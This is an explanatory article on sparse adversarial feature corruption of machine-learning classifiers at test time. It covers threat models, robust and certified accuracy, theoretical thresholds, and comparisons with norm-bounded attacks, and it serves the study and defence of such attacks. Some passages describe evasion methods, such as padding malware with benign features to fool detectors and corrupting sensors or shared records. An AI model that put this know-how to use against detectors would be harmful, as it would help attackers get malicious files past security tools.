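# Adversarial Feature Corruption at Test Time

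## What the attacker can change and what the defender can see

Adversarial feature corruption at test time is an attack on a machine-learning classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as spam or legitimate mail. Each input is a row of d features, which are measured items such as table columns, pixels or sensor readings. The attacker replaces the values of a few features in an input so that the classifier gives the wrong label. Developers first train the classifier on examples whose labels they know, then use it on new inputs whose labels they do not know. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), calls this second stage deployment. Researchers mostly call it test time, and they call an attack at this stage evasion.

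### The threat model

Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its true label. Before f receives x, the attacker replaces it with an input x′ that differs from x in at most k of its d features. The constraint is ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ k, where the L0 norm counts the entries that differ. The number k is the attacker's budget, and an attack limited in this way is called a sparse or L0 attack. *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) uses this model, drawing training and test inputs independently from one distribution and then letting the attacker corrupt up to k features of every test input.

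The budget limits only how many features the attacker can change. A temperature reading of 20 may become 21 or 9,000, and either counts as one change. The attacker can also choose different features for each input, perhaps 3 and 17 in one and 8 and 40 in the next. With 100 features and a budget of five, there are more than 75 million possible sets of five. The defender does not know which set the attacker chose, or whether the attacker changed the input at all.

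Measuring an attack by the number of features it changes suits data in which the distance between values means little. Mesterharm and colleagues give the example of categorical features, where no natural scale measures how far "married" is from "widowed". Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, make the same argument for tables whose columns differ in type or scale. A norm-bounded attack, by contrast, may change every feature, but only by a small total or maximum amount. That limit is hard to interpret when one column holds income and another holds blood type.

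The correct answer remains y, the label of the original input, however the attacker changes that input. Research on images usually also requires that a person still see the same object in the altered picture. Mesterharm and colleagues drop that requirement. Their attacker may turn an input into an ordinary example of another class, and the resulting error still counts against the classifier. Defence is therefore possible only where the data are redundant enough that the label can still be determined from the remaining features when some are lost.

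NIST groups attacks by how much the attacker knows, from white-box attacks, where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, to black-box attacks, where the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge and might, for example, know the model's design but not its parameters. NIST regards black-box attacks as more practical and white-box attacks as the way to test a system against the worst case. It treats adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence in place, as part of the white-box case.

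*Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) assumes a worst-case attacker, who chooses features for each input "with full knowledge of the inner workings" of the classifier but cannot alter the classifier itself. A guarantee that holds against this attacker also holds against one who knows less.

### Accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy at budget k is the share that it still labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

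Pr[ f(x′) = y for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₀ ≤ k ]

For most classifiers, nobody can compute robust accuracy directly, because there are too many sets of features to try and numerical features can take endless values. Testers instead run a particular attack and count the answers that stay correct. A better attack might make more of them wrong, so the count gives only an upper estimate.

A certificate, which provides the lower bound, is a proof that a prediction cannot change while at most a stated number of features are corrupted. Some certificates hold with certainty, while others, as Hammoudeh and Lowd explain, hold only with a probability that the defender sets in advance. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so certified accuracy counts only the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certificates cover at least a chosen number of corrupted features.

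Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 clean inputs correctly. The best attack tried so far with a budget of five leaves 710 correct, and 520 of the correct predictions are certified for a budget of five or more. Robust accuracy on those inputs is then between 52% and 71%, assuming the certificates are correct. A vendor's claim of "71% robust" would depend on the attack as well as the classifier, because a stronger attack could lower the figure.

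### No labels after deployment

The defender gets no label feedback, so it is never told the correct answer after a prediction. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) classifies the delay between an input and its label as immediate, delayed or infinite, and the infinite case applies here.

Few real systems wait forever for labels, but many wait so long that the difference doesn't matter. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists fraud that the bank confirms only after a dispute, diagnoses that need laboratory results, and loans that default months after the decision. Sometimes the decision itself prevents a label from ever arriving, as when a lender turns down an applicant and so never learns whether that person would have repaid. When there is a real attacker, only the attacker knows at once that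 the classifier has failed, and they have a strong incentive not to reveal it.

This condition rules out online learning, which would otherwise be a natural response to a changing opponent. In the setting of *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988), a learner answers, finds out whether the answer was right, and adjusts before the next example. The paper's algorithm, Winnow, keeps a weight for each yes-or-no feature and answers "yes" if the weights of the features present add up to at least a threshold. After a wrong "no" it multiplies the weights of the features that were present by a factor greater than one, and after a wrong "yes" it shrinks them. A feature that keeps misleading the learner soon has little effect on the answer. *Tracking Linear-threshold Concepts with Winnow* (Mesterharm, 2003) extends the method to targets that change over time and proves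 a limit on the number of mistakes.

Each of those adjustments requires the learner to know that it has made a mistake. Without labels, the weights do not change after training. Mesterharm and colleagues therefore describe the problem without feedback as more difficult and aim for a fixed classifier that is robust from the start. Feedback would help most when the same features stay corrupted, because an attacker who can choose again can corrupt other features once the learner has lowered the weights of the last ones.

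Without labels for the incoming data, the defender also cannot measure accuracy or detect a rising error rate. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* points out that several standard detectors of changing data compute their statistics only on cases whose labels have arrived. The defender still has the labelled data from before deployment, some of which can be held back for testing, and the unlabelled inputs, which some defences inspect for signs of corruption. The defender has to choose the budget, train the classifier and measure its robustness before it goes into use.

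### Filters, sensors and shared records

Spam and malware filters are the oldest setting for these attacks. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) note in *More Is Never Less* that Lowd and Meek got spam past filters more than twenty years ago by adding "good words" typical of legitimate mail. Malware authors now use a similar method against detectors whose features are the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls, adding harmless-looking code until the benign features outweigh the malicious ones. In an earlier experiment that Herzog and colleagues cite, inserting content into malicious PDF files cut a detector's scores from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

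These attackers have less freedom over values than the model allows. They mostly add features and seldom remove them, because the malware needs its own parts to run. In Bodmas, a collection of Windows malware, an attacker can alter only 17 of the 2,381 features without breaking the file, according to *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026). A defence that withstands arbitrary changes to values is stronger than it needs to be in this respect. But attackers can change many features at once, because a block of code transplanted from a benign app brings all its features with it. In the same study, the attacker could work with 200 or even 1,000 of the 16,978 features in a set of Android apps, so a certificate that covers changes to only five features would offer little protection there.

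A bank of sensors fits the model more closely, since an attacker who has taken over a sensor can make it report anything. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) makes nearly the same assumption in control engineering, where at most a fixed number of sensors report arbitrary values and the engineer does not know which. But its compromised sensors stay the same over time. An attacker who can choose different sensors each time can also keep choosing the same ones, so a defence against that attacker works here too, though it gives up the chance to identify the compromised sensors by watching them over a long period.

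The set of corrupted features can change with each prediction even when nobody is attacking. Mesterharm and colleagues came to the problem through a system that measures a device's electromagnetic emissions in 1,024 frequency bands and infers what the device is doing. Intermittent radio noise could spoil different bands from one prediction to the next. Dekel and colleagues give a medical example in which a contaminated blood sample ruins some test results and leaves the others intact. The corruption in these cases isn't simple random noise, but a classifier that withstands the worst choice of k features will withstand it too.

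In the last setting, known as vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different columns of data about the same people and compute a prediction together without pooling that data. A bank might hold account histories while a financial technology firm holds income records. *ADI* (2022) shows how one dishonest participant can craft inputs that dominate the joint result whatever the others contribute, for instance so that every applicant gets a high credit score. The attacker in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) tampers only with selected cases and sends contributions that are statistically almost indistinguishable from honest ones.

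The budget here has to cover everything the dishonest party supplies. If that party supplies 15 of the 40 columns, a defence against three corrupted features is inadequate. The defender may do better to treat all of each party's columns as a single feature and check whether the prediction still holds if any one party's columns are lost.

### Poisoning is a different attack

All of this assumes that the training data are sound. In a poisoning attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker interferes during training, for example by inserting or modifying training examples, which produces a faulty classifier. In an evasion attack, the classifier is the one its developers intended, and the attacker alters only its inputs. A backdoor attack requires access to both the training data and the inputs, because the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to the trained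 classifier's inputs.

Test-time corruption is easy to separate from training-time poisoning in a spam filter, but harder to separate with sensors or shared records. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an attacker who controls one sensor can alter that sensor's column in every row, in both training and test data. This can poison 100% of the training examples, though only in one feature each, so a guarantee that covers only test inputs no longer applies. Anyone who trains on data from the sources they distrust at test time needs a stronger guarantee than this threat model requires.

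### From deleted features to arbitrary values

Researchers have given the attacker more freedom over the years. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) allowed the attacker only to delete features, by setting up to k of them to zero in each input. The attacker could choose a different set for each input. Their examples were dead camera pixels and telltale words that disappear from spam. They also considered a weaker attacker who must delete the same features from every input.

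In the longer version of Dekel and Shamir's 2008 paper, Dekel and colleagues gave each feature an importance value and let the attacker remove any set of features whose total value stayed under a cap. If every feature has the value 1, the cap is the budget k. They also studied corruption, but the attacker chose only which features to corrupt, and the new values were drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of zero.

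Mesterharm and colleagues also let the attacker choose the corrupted values. They explicitly made the absence of labels part of the problem, although the two earlier groups had likewise trained classifiers that stayed fixed after deployment.

The damage an attacker can do depends heavily on which values it can write. Suppose a classifier adds up ten features and answers "yes" if the total is above zero, and all ten features of an input equal 1. If the attacker can change one feature, deleting it lowers the total from 10 to 9, and replacing it with random noise between −1 and 1 leaves the total between 8 and 10. An attacker who can write any number could enter −100, which lowers the total to −91 and flips the answer. Yes-or-no features rule out such extreme values, but deletion still covers only half of what an attacker can do to them. It can't turn a 0 into a 1, so it doesn't model a spammer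 who adds good words.

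## Why an attacker does more harm than random noise

An attacker chooses which features to change and what values to write in them, whereas with random noise both are left to chance. In an intermediate case, the features are picked at random and the attacker chooses the values. For example, malicious software might infect one electricity meter in a hundred, more or less at random, and let its author make those meters report anything. A simple model shows how much each choice adds to the damage.

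### A model with 10,000 weak features

Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, study data with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. In their simplest example, each of the d features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 1/√d if the label is +1 or −1/√d if the label is −1. With d = 10,000, the means are 0.01 and −0.01.

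A single feature is almost useless for predicting the label, because it is positive 50.4% of the time under one label and 49.6% under the other, but all the features together are quite informative. The best classifier for clean inputs adds up the features and predicts +1 if the total is positive. When the label is +1, the total has a mean of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100. The classifier errs when the total is more than one standard deviation below this mean, which happens 15.9% of the time.

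If noise with mean 0 and variance 1 replaces 110 features picked at random, the other 9,890 still give the total a mean of 98.9. The standard deviation stays at 100, so the error rises only to about 16.1%. If noise replaces 5,000 features, the mean falls to 50 and the error rises to about 31%. The error reaches 50%, which is chance level, only when noise has replaced all 10,000.

An attacker who picks the values can do as much harm as random noise with far fewer changes. If the attacker can set a feature to any value, changing one feature is enough, as in the earlier example with ten features. Delgosha and colleagues point out that every linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, fails completely when the attacker can change one feature.

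Limiting the values helps only a little. Suppose the system ignores readings outside the range −4 to 4, and an input with label +1 has a total of 100. Writing −4 into random features lowers the total by about 4 each time, so about 25 changes flip the answer. An attacker who also picks the features will overwrite the largest values first. Each change then lowers the total by about 7, so about 14 changes are enough to flip the answer.

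### Hiding the label from every classifier

A better classifier than the simple sum would resist those attacks. Delgosha and colleagues describe an attack that no classifier can resist, even one designed with full knowledge of the attack, because it removes the information about the label from the input. The attacker needs to know the true label and the two normal distributions, but nothing about the classifier.

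Take one feature of an input whose label is +1. At any positive value x, the bell curve for +1 is slightly higher than the curve for −1. The ratio of the lower curve to the higher one is

exp(−(x + 0.01)²/2) / exp(−(x − 0.01)²/2) = exp(−0.02x).

The attacker leaves the feature alone if its value is zero or negative, since such a value already favours the wrong label. If the value is positive, the attacker keeps it with probability exp(−0.02x) and otherwise replaces it with a random number between −1 and 1. A value of 1 therefore survives 98.0% of the time and a value of 3 survives 94.2% of the time. For inputs with label −1 the attacker does the reverse, keeping all positive values and replacing some negative ones. (The paper's description of the rule swaps the probabilities of keeping and replacing a value, but its proof has them as given here.)

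For positive values, this rule lowers the +1 curve to the height of the −1 curve. For negative values, the +1 curve is already the lower one and doesn't change. The values the attacker keeps therefore follow the lower of the two curves everywhere, and the same is true when the label is −1. The replacement values are equally common under both labels and have the same distribution. Each feature therefore has the same distribution under both labels. Because the features are independent, the whole input does too, so a classifier can only guess the label.

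Under +1, 50.4% of values are positive, compared with 49.6% under −1. The attacker keeps enough positive values to match the −1 share and replaces the rest. The replaced values make up 0.798% of the total before rounding, or about 80 of the 10,000 features.

The exact number of replacements the attacker needs varies from input to input, with a standard deviation of about 9. A budget of 110 is more than three standard deviations above the average, so the attacker would need more than that on fewer than one input in a thousand and can leave those inputs unchanged. The best possible classifier then has an error of at least 49.9%. The same number of random replacements raised the error of the simple sum from 15.9% to 16.1%.

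### How the threshold grows with the number of features

The means in this example shrink as 1/√d, where d is the number of features, so the clean error stays at 15.9% for any d. The attacker needs to change about 0.8 × √d features, which is about 80 out of 10,000 (0.8%) or 800 out of a million (0.08%). To do the same damage, random noise has to replace a fixed share of the features, whatever d is.

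Delgosha and colleagues prove that the threshold is √d, up to logarithmic factors. If the budget grows more slowly than √(d/log d), a suitable classifier's error approaches the clean error as d increases. If the budget is √d · log d or more, no classifier does better than guessing in the limit. The classifier that reaches the threshold drops the k highest and k lowest weighted values before summing the rest. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) reports near-optimal results for the same kind of truncated score.

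For the defender, this guarantee is purely asymptotic. Write Φ̄(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The proof then limits the truncated classifier's error to at most

1/√(2 log d) + Φ̄(1 − 16k√(2 log d)/√d).

With 10,000 features and a budget of one, the first term is 0.23 and the second is 0.38. Their sum, 0.61, is worse than a coin toss, so the bound is already uninformative at k = 1. With a million features, the first term alone is still 0.19. The truncated classifier may well do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The attacker's side of the result does hold at realistic sizes, as the calculation with 110 features shows.

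Whether the threshold is sharp depends on how the evidence is spread across the features. If a single feature is somewhat stronger than the rest, the threshold stays near √d, because the classifier can discard that feature. In another of the paper's examples, the features range from a few strong ones to many weak ones, in blocks that double in size but carry equal total evidence. The attacker can erase the small blocks of strong features with a small budget, so the error rises gradually as the budget grows. For large d, the best achievable error is about 24% at a budget near the fourth root of d and reaches 50% near √d. The paper's matching limits for attacker and defender also assume that the features are independent once the label is known.

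### What choosing the features adds

In the Gaussian example, most of the attacker's power comes from choosing the values. Suppose the attacker controls each feature with probability q and cannot see its original value. The untouched features still follow the two original curves, which differ by an area of 0.00798. The attacker can fill that gap by drawing false values from the region where the −1 curve is higher when the label is +1, and vice versa. The two labels become indistinguishable once q/(1 − q) reaches 0.00798, when the attacker controls about 79 random features. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) derives limits on statistical estimation from the same condition.

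An attacker who sees the values and chooses which features to change can hide the label with about 40 changes, half as many as Delgosha and colleagues' rule needs. Their rule replaces an informative value with a neutral one, which only removes evidence for the true label. Reversing the value's sign instead, such as changing 1.3 to −1.3, also adds the same amount of evidence for the other label.

The factor of two also holds beyond this example. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies tests that decide which of two known distributions produced a set of independent samples. In the Gaussian example, each input is such a set and each feature is one sample. The paper compares an attacker who chooses false values that replace true ones at random with a stronger attacker who also chooses which true values to replace. Up to a constant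 factor, a test needs no more samples against the stronger attacker than against the weaker one at twice the corruption rate. If the stronger attacker can also see all the samples first, this still holds when the weaker attacker's rate is raised above double by an arbitrarily small amount.

But a factor of two can still decide the outcome. Vallinayagam and colleagues also construct pairs of distributions for which a tiny increase in the corruption rate greatly increases the number of samples needed. For some pairs, a test tuned to a rate slightly below the true one fails completely.

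In other problems, seeing the data first helps the attacker much more. In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) consider a tester who must decide whether the mean of many-dimensional normal data is zero or has moved some distance in an unknown direction. One attacker chooses the false samples before the true ones are drawn, and another chooses after seeing the true ones. When the number of dimensions is very large, the samples needed grow with the cube of the corrupted share against the first attacker and with its square against the second. At a share of 1%, the tester needs roughly 100 times as many samples against the second attacker, ignoring constants and logarithms. The gap remains even if the attacker can only add samples, so it comes from seeing the data. Canonne and colleagues also give strong evidence that testers limited to fast algorithms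 need the larger number of samples against either attacker.

### When neighbouring features support one another

Each position reading from a moving object is close to the last, so a reading can be checked against its neighbours, unlike the features in the Gaussian example. An attacker who chooses which readings to corrupt can corrupt a whole neighbourhood at once, so in such data the choice of readings can matter as much as the choice of false values.

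*Kalman Filtering with Adversarial Corruptions* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) shows this for tracking a changing state from noisy measurements. The standard method, the Kalman filter, can go wrong by any amount after a single bad reading. The paper presents a filter that tolerates arbitrary false readings at random times, as long as they make up less than half of the total, and proves that no filter can offer a comparable guarantee if the attacker picks the times.

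The proof uses an object that takes a random step at each moment. Suppose there are 10,000 readings of its position and the attacker may replace 1% of them, or 100. The attacker invents a second path that splits from the true one 200 steps before the end, then replaces a random half of the last 200 readings with readings from the invented path. The data then fit both paths equally well, so nobody can tell which is real. By the end, the two paths are typically about 20 units apart, whereas an uncorrupted reading is off by about one unit. If the corrupted 1% fell at random times, only about two of those 200 readings would be false, and they would be easy to spot against the other 198.

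Hopkins and Li (2024), in *Adversarially-Robust Inference on Trees via Belief Propagation*, prove limits for the two cases that involve an attacker and compare them with a known result for random noise. Their data come from a tree whose root has a hidden sign, plus or minus, which serves as the label. Each child copies its parent's sign slightly more often than not. The classifier sees only the signs of the leaves, which serve as the features, and must infer the root's sign. The bias measures how strongly a child's sign depends on its parent's, and a bias of 0.1 means that the two match 55% of the time.

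| Who picks the features | Who picks the values | Changes that hide the label in the Gaussian example | Share of leaves that hides the root's sign in a deep tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | All 10,000 | No fixed share of flipped leaves below 50% |
| Chance | The attacker | About 79 | A constant multiple of the bias |
| The attacker | The attacker | About 40 | A share that shrinks towards zero as the tree deepens |

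Hopkins and Li cite earlier work for the result on random flips. It holds even though a flip rate of, say, 30% corrupts a very large number of leaves, because the errors are independent and largely cancel out.

In the intermediate case, some leaves are marked at random, and the attacker sees every leaf before deciding which of the marked ones to flip. Hopkins and Li prove that the root's sign remains recoverable if the marked share is at most a quarter of the bias, which is 2.5% for a bias of 0.1. The tree must also be deep enough, and each node must have enough children for the signal to be well above the minimum needed without an attacker. It is not known whether a weaker signal would be enough. Ordinary belief propagation recovers the sign by working upwards from the leaves and computing the probability of each sign at every node, and it can be run without knowing anything about the attack.

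An attacker who can choose which leaves to flip can imitate the tree that would have grown from the opposite root while flipping as few as possible. With a bias of 0.1, only about a tenth of the root's children need to differ between the two trees. Among the children of those that differ, again only about a tenth need to change, and the branches below the root's other children can stay the same. The share of leaves to flip is therefore about 10% after one level, 1% after two and 0.1% after three.

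Those flips are all in the few branches where every ancestor has also changed. If the locations are random, the attacker can't concentrate changes this way, and the uncorrupted leaves nearby outweigh the corrupted ones. Hopkins and Li confirm that concentration matters by showing that the root's sign can still be recovered when an attacker picks the leaves but may flip only a fixed number in each subtree of a certain height.

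The random path and the tree don't model any particular classifier. But pixels, sensor readings and related table columns also depend on one another, so the small advantage an attacker gets from choosing features in the Gaussian example is probably a poor guide to such data.

### What a test with random noise can tell a defender

A noise test estimates a classifier's average accuracy over many random corruptions. Robust accuracy depends on the worst corruption within the budget, which random sampling is very unlikely to find. If fresh noise replaces 110 random features of the earlier input with a total of 100, the total falls by about 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 15. A fall of 100 would flip the answer, but a tester would need roughly 80 billion tries to see one. An attacker restricted to values between −4 and 4 can flip the same answer by changing 14 features.

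A vendor who tested this classifier with 110 noisy features would measure 83.9% accuracy, barely below the 84.1% on clean data. The figure would be correct, but calling the classifier "robust to 110 corrupted features" would badly mislead a buyer who expects an attacker. A bad result on the noise test is more useful, because if random noise within the budget causes many errors, an attacker with the same budget and freedom over values will cause at least as many.

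Attacks that change every feature slightly show a similar gap. According to *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest harmful change before it alters the answer, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is about 100 times as large. The paper also covers an intermediate case, in which the attacker picks the worst change within a limited set of randomly chosen directions. With 100 such directions, the factor falls from 100 to 10.

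Random noise is still the right model when nobody chooses which features are corrupted or what values they take. Whether a sensor wears out or loses its radio connection doesn't depend on the label or on which features the classifier relies on. A worst-case analysis would overstate the harm from such failures. In the Gaussian example, corrupting 110 features makes the classifier useless in the worst case, but 110 random sensor failures would lower accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. A defender who relied on the worst-case analysis might pay for a lot of unnecessary redundancy.

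Sensor failures are even easier to handle if the sensors report them. Chen and colleagues note that the ordinary Kalman filter remains optimal when readings drop out at random and it is known which are missing. In the Gaussian example, if the 5,000 dead features are known, the classifier can leave them out of its sum. Its error is then about 24%, compared with 31% if their noise is included.

But the noise in the test has to resemble the real faults. Sensors that share a power supply fail together, so a test that picks each failure independently will underestimate the harm. A broken sensor may also stick at an extreme value instead of producing mild noise, and one reading stuck at −10,000 would make the simple sum output −1 every time. A tester can avoid both mistakes by replaying faults recorded on the actual equipment. If someone could cause the faults on purpose, for instance by jamming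 selected sensors, a noise test is not enough.

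## How changing a few features differs from changing all of them slightly

Most published work on attacks and defences concerns norm-bounded attacks, which limit the size of the change to the input by one of three measures. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one feature, the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Many claims of robustness assume one of these limits, so they are weak evidence of what happens when an attacker overwrites a few features completely.

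### The shape of the allowed changes

An input with two features can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. An attacker with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 can move the point anywhere within a square that extends 0.1 to each side of it. Under an L2 limit the region is a disc, and under an L1 limit it is a diamond. A sparse attacker with a budget of one can move the point any distance horizontally or vertically, but not both, so the region is a cross with infinitely long arms.

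The square, disc and diamond are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. The cross is not convex, because the attacker can reach a point on the right arm or a point on the top arm but not the point halfway between them, which differs from the original in both features. If the attacker can change up to k of d features, the region is a union of flat k-dimensional slices, one for each choice of k features.

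If an attacker can change either one of two features by any amount, the inputs they can reach form a cross with endless arms. A common shortcut in optimisation is to replace an awkward region like this with the smallest convex region that contains it. Here that is the whole plane, so a defender who did this would be defending against every possible input. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) also shows that a full-size change to one feature is large enough to make the classifier's gradient misleading, which makes the gradient less useful to attackers.

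### Why every linear classifier fails

Suppose a linear classifier answers +1 when its score, the weighted sum of the features minus a threshold, is positive. If the score is s and feature i has a non-zero weight wᵢ, changing that feature by −(s + 1)/wᵢ brings the score to exactly −1. With a score of 50 and a weight of 0.001, the feature has to change by −51,000, but this still counts as changing only one feature.

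This attack works on every input and in both directions, so a linear classifier with any non-zero weight has a robust accuracy of zero at k = 1. Setting every weight to zero is better, because the classifier then always gives the same answer and is right half the time if the two labels are equally common. Delgosha and colleagues give an error of 1/2 for linear classifiers in general, but that is the error of the constant classifier. They also note that the best robust classifier for the same Gaussian data is often linear under norm-bounded attacks.

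Delgosha and colleagues also repeat an overly broad claim that piecewise linear classifiers, including standard neural networks with ReLU units, fail completely against sparse attacks. The median of three features is piecewise linear, yet an attacker who changes one feature can't push it outside the range of the other two. Delgosha and colleagues' own truncated sum is also piecewise linear.

### When values have a range

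Features often have a limited range. Pixels usually run from 0 to 1, and a system can reject a temperature of 9,000 degrees. If every feature must lie between 0 and 1, changing feature i can lower a linear score by at most |wᵢ| times the distance from its current value to the harmful end of the range. The worst attack that changes up to k features picks the k with the largest products. A positive score stays positive exactly when it exceeds the sum of those k products, so the defender can compute a linear classifier's robust accuracy on a test set exactly, without running any attack.

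Limiting features to a range also changes what a norm-bounded attacker does. Without a range, the best L1 attack on a linear score uses its whole allowance on the feature with the largest weight. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that when values must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker pushes that feature to the end of its range, then does the same to the feature with the next largest weight, and so on until the allowance runs out. The usual L1 limit for small colour images is 12. If the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attack with this limit changes slightly more than 24 of an image's 3,072 numbers on average, which makes it much like a sparse attack.

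### Distances between categories and units

In tabular data, the size of a change often depends on arbitrary encoding choices. If the codes for blood types A, B, AB and O are 1, 2, 3 and 4, changing A to O is three times as large as changing A to B. If each type has its own column of zeros and ones, every change of blood type has an L2 size of √2, or about 1.41. An L2 limit of 0.5 then forbids all such changes, and a limit of 1.5 allows any of them.

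Using the same limit for every feature also causes trouble because features have different units. A limit that allows an age to change by 10 years allows an income to change by $10 if income is recorded in dollars, but by $10,000 if it is recorded in thousands. Dividing each column by its spread removes the units, but the limit then depends on how much people in the data differ, which has little to do with how much a forger can change.

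Falsifying an income counts as one change, whatever the currency or unit. But the count depends on what the defender treats as a feature. Changing a blood type stored as four columns, one per type, alters two of them, so a defence that counts columns has to allow two changes. Sparse attacks on colour images usually count a pixel as one feature, although it holds three numbers. Rules relating the columns of a real table further restrict what an attacker can write.

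### Whether the true label survives

Image research usually relies on a norm limit to ensure that an altered picture keeps its true label, according to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). Under the definition in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), a change that alters the true label is not adversarial.

Changing a few features can easily change the true label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered 100 images of handwritten digits. For each one, their program found a similar image of a different digit, lined the two up, and copied only some of the differing clusters of pixels into the original. They asked people to label the results. For 55 of the 100 digits, more than 70% of the people agreed on a new label. In one case,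 changing 20 of the 784 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

Large norm limits also allow changes that alter the true label. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4, changes made by hand gave 88% of the digits a new label. One classifier was certified as robust on 87% of test images at that limit, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits because it kept its original answer after the digit had changed. The usual L-infinity limit for colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03, which is far too small to change what the image shows.

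If a picture of a 3 is altered so that it shows a 5, whether a classifier should still output "3" depends on the definition of robustness. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) distinguishes a definition that requires the true label of the altered input from one that requires the label of the original input. The robust accuracy formula given earlier uses the original label.

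The choice of correct label should depend on whether the attacker has changed the world or only the record of it. If someone repaints a 3 on a sign as a 5, the sign now shows a 5. But a patient whose blood results are falsified still has the same disease, even if the new results are typical of another one. Hijacked sensors and false columns in shared records also change only the record, so the original label is still correct.

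Mesterharm and colleagues point out that high accuracy can also be impossible, whatever the method, when an adversary can change a few features. Suppose the label is "yes" only when three conditions all hold, and each condition appears in just one feature. Changing one of those features turns a "yes" input into an ordinary "no" input.

### Why using few features can help or hurt

*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares two ways of condensing an image before a small neural network classifies it. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the pixels with weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation between images as possible. The study used 100 to 200 of these sums. Sparse PCA also sets most of the weights to zero. For handwritten digits, each sum kept about 5% of its weights.

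The PCA and sparse PCA versions were almost equally accurate on clean images. When a one-step attack could change every pixel by up to 0.1, accuracy on the digits fell below 80% with PCA but stayed above 95% with sparse PCA. At 0.2, it was close to chance with PCA and around 70% with sparse PCA. Sparse PCA's advantage was smaller under L2 limits, and slight against an attack with access only to the classifier's outputs.

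Mesterharm and colleagues expect the opposite under sparse attacks. They suggest that algorithms that minimise the number of relevant features are more vulnerable because they may discard redundancy. They didn't test this directly, and Steunou and colleagues didn't test a sparse attack.

Suppose an input has 100 features, each between 0 and 1. When the label is +1, four strong features equal 0.9 and 96 weak ones equal 0.55. When the label is −1, the strong features equal 0.1 and the weak ones equal 0.45. A narrow classifier subtracts 0.5 from each of the four strong features and adds the results, while a wide classifier does the same with all 100 features. For label +1, the narrow score is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 and the wide score is 1.6 + 96 × 0.05 = 6.4.

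| What the attack limits | Narrow classifier fails at | Wide classifier fails at |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to any feature (L-infinity) | 0.4 | 0.064 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Number of changed features (L0) | 2 | 10 |

A weak feature adds 0.05 to the score, but an attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 can subtract 0.1 from each contribution. Under that attack, the 96 weak features lower the score overall. A sparse attacker has to overwrite features one at a time. Setting a strong feature to 0 lowers either classifier's score by 0.9, so two changes defeat the narrow classifier. Defeating the wide one takes ten changes, to all four strong features and six weak ones.

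If the allowed range of feature values doesn't restrict the attack, a norm-bounded attack succeeds once its limit reaches the score divided by a norm of the weights. That norm is the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity attacks, the square root of the sum of squared weights for L2, and the largest absolute weight for L1. Steunou and colleagues prove the L-infinity and L2 guarantees for sparse PCA followed by a linear classifier. Setting weights to zero doesn't reduce the largest weight, but it can greatly reduce the sum of the absolute weights, which helps only if the score shrinks less than the sum does.

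*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) applies the same relationship to training. Penalising the largest weight produces many weights of similar size, which protects best against L1 attacks, while penalising the sum of the weights leaves few non-zero weights and protects against L-infinity attacks. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) also links sparse weights to L-infinity robustness in linear models, but finds that dense weights can be nearly optimal under its L2 measure of robustness.

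Demontis and colleagues tested their prediction on spam and on malicious PDF files. Their spam filter used 200 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a certain word appeared, so the L1 distance was the number of words changed. In both tests, the classifier trained with a penalty on its largest weight lost accuracy most slowly. A mixture of the two penalties gave reasonable security with far fewer non-zero weights.

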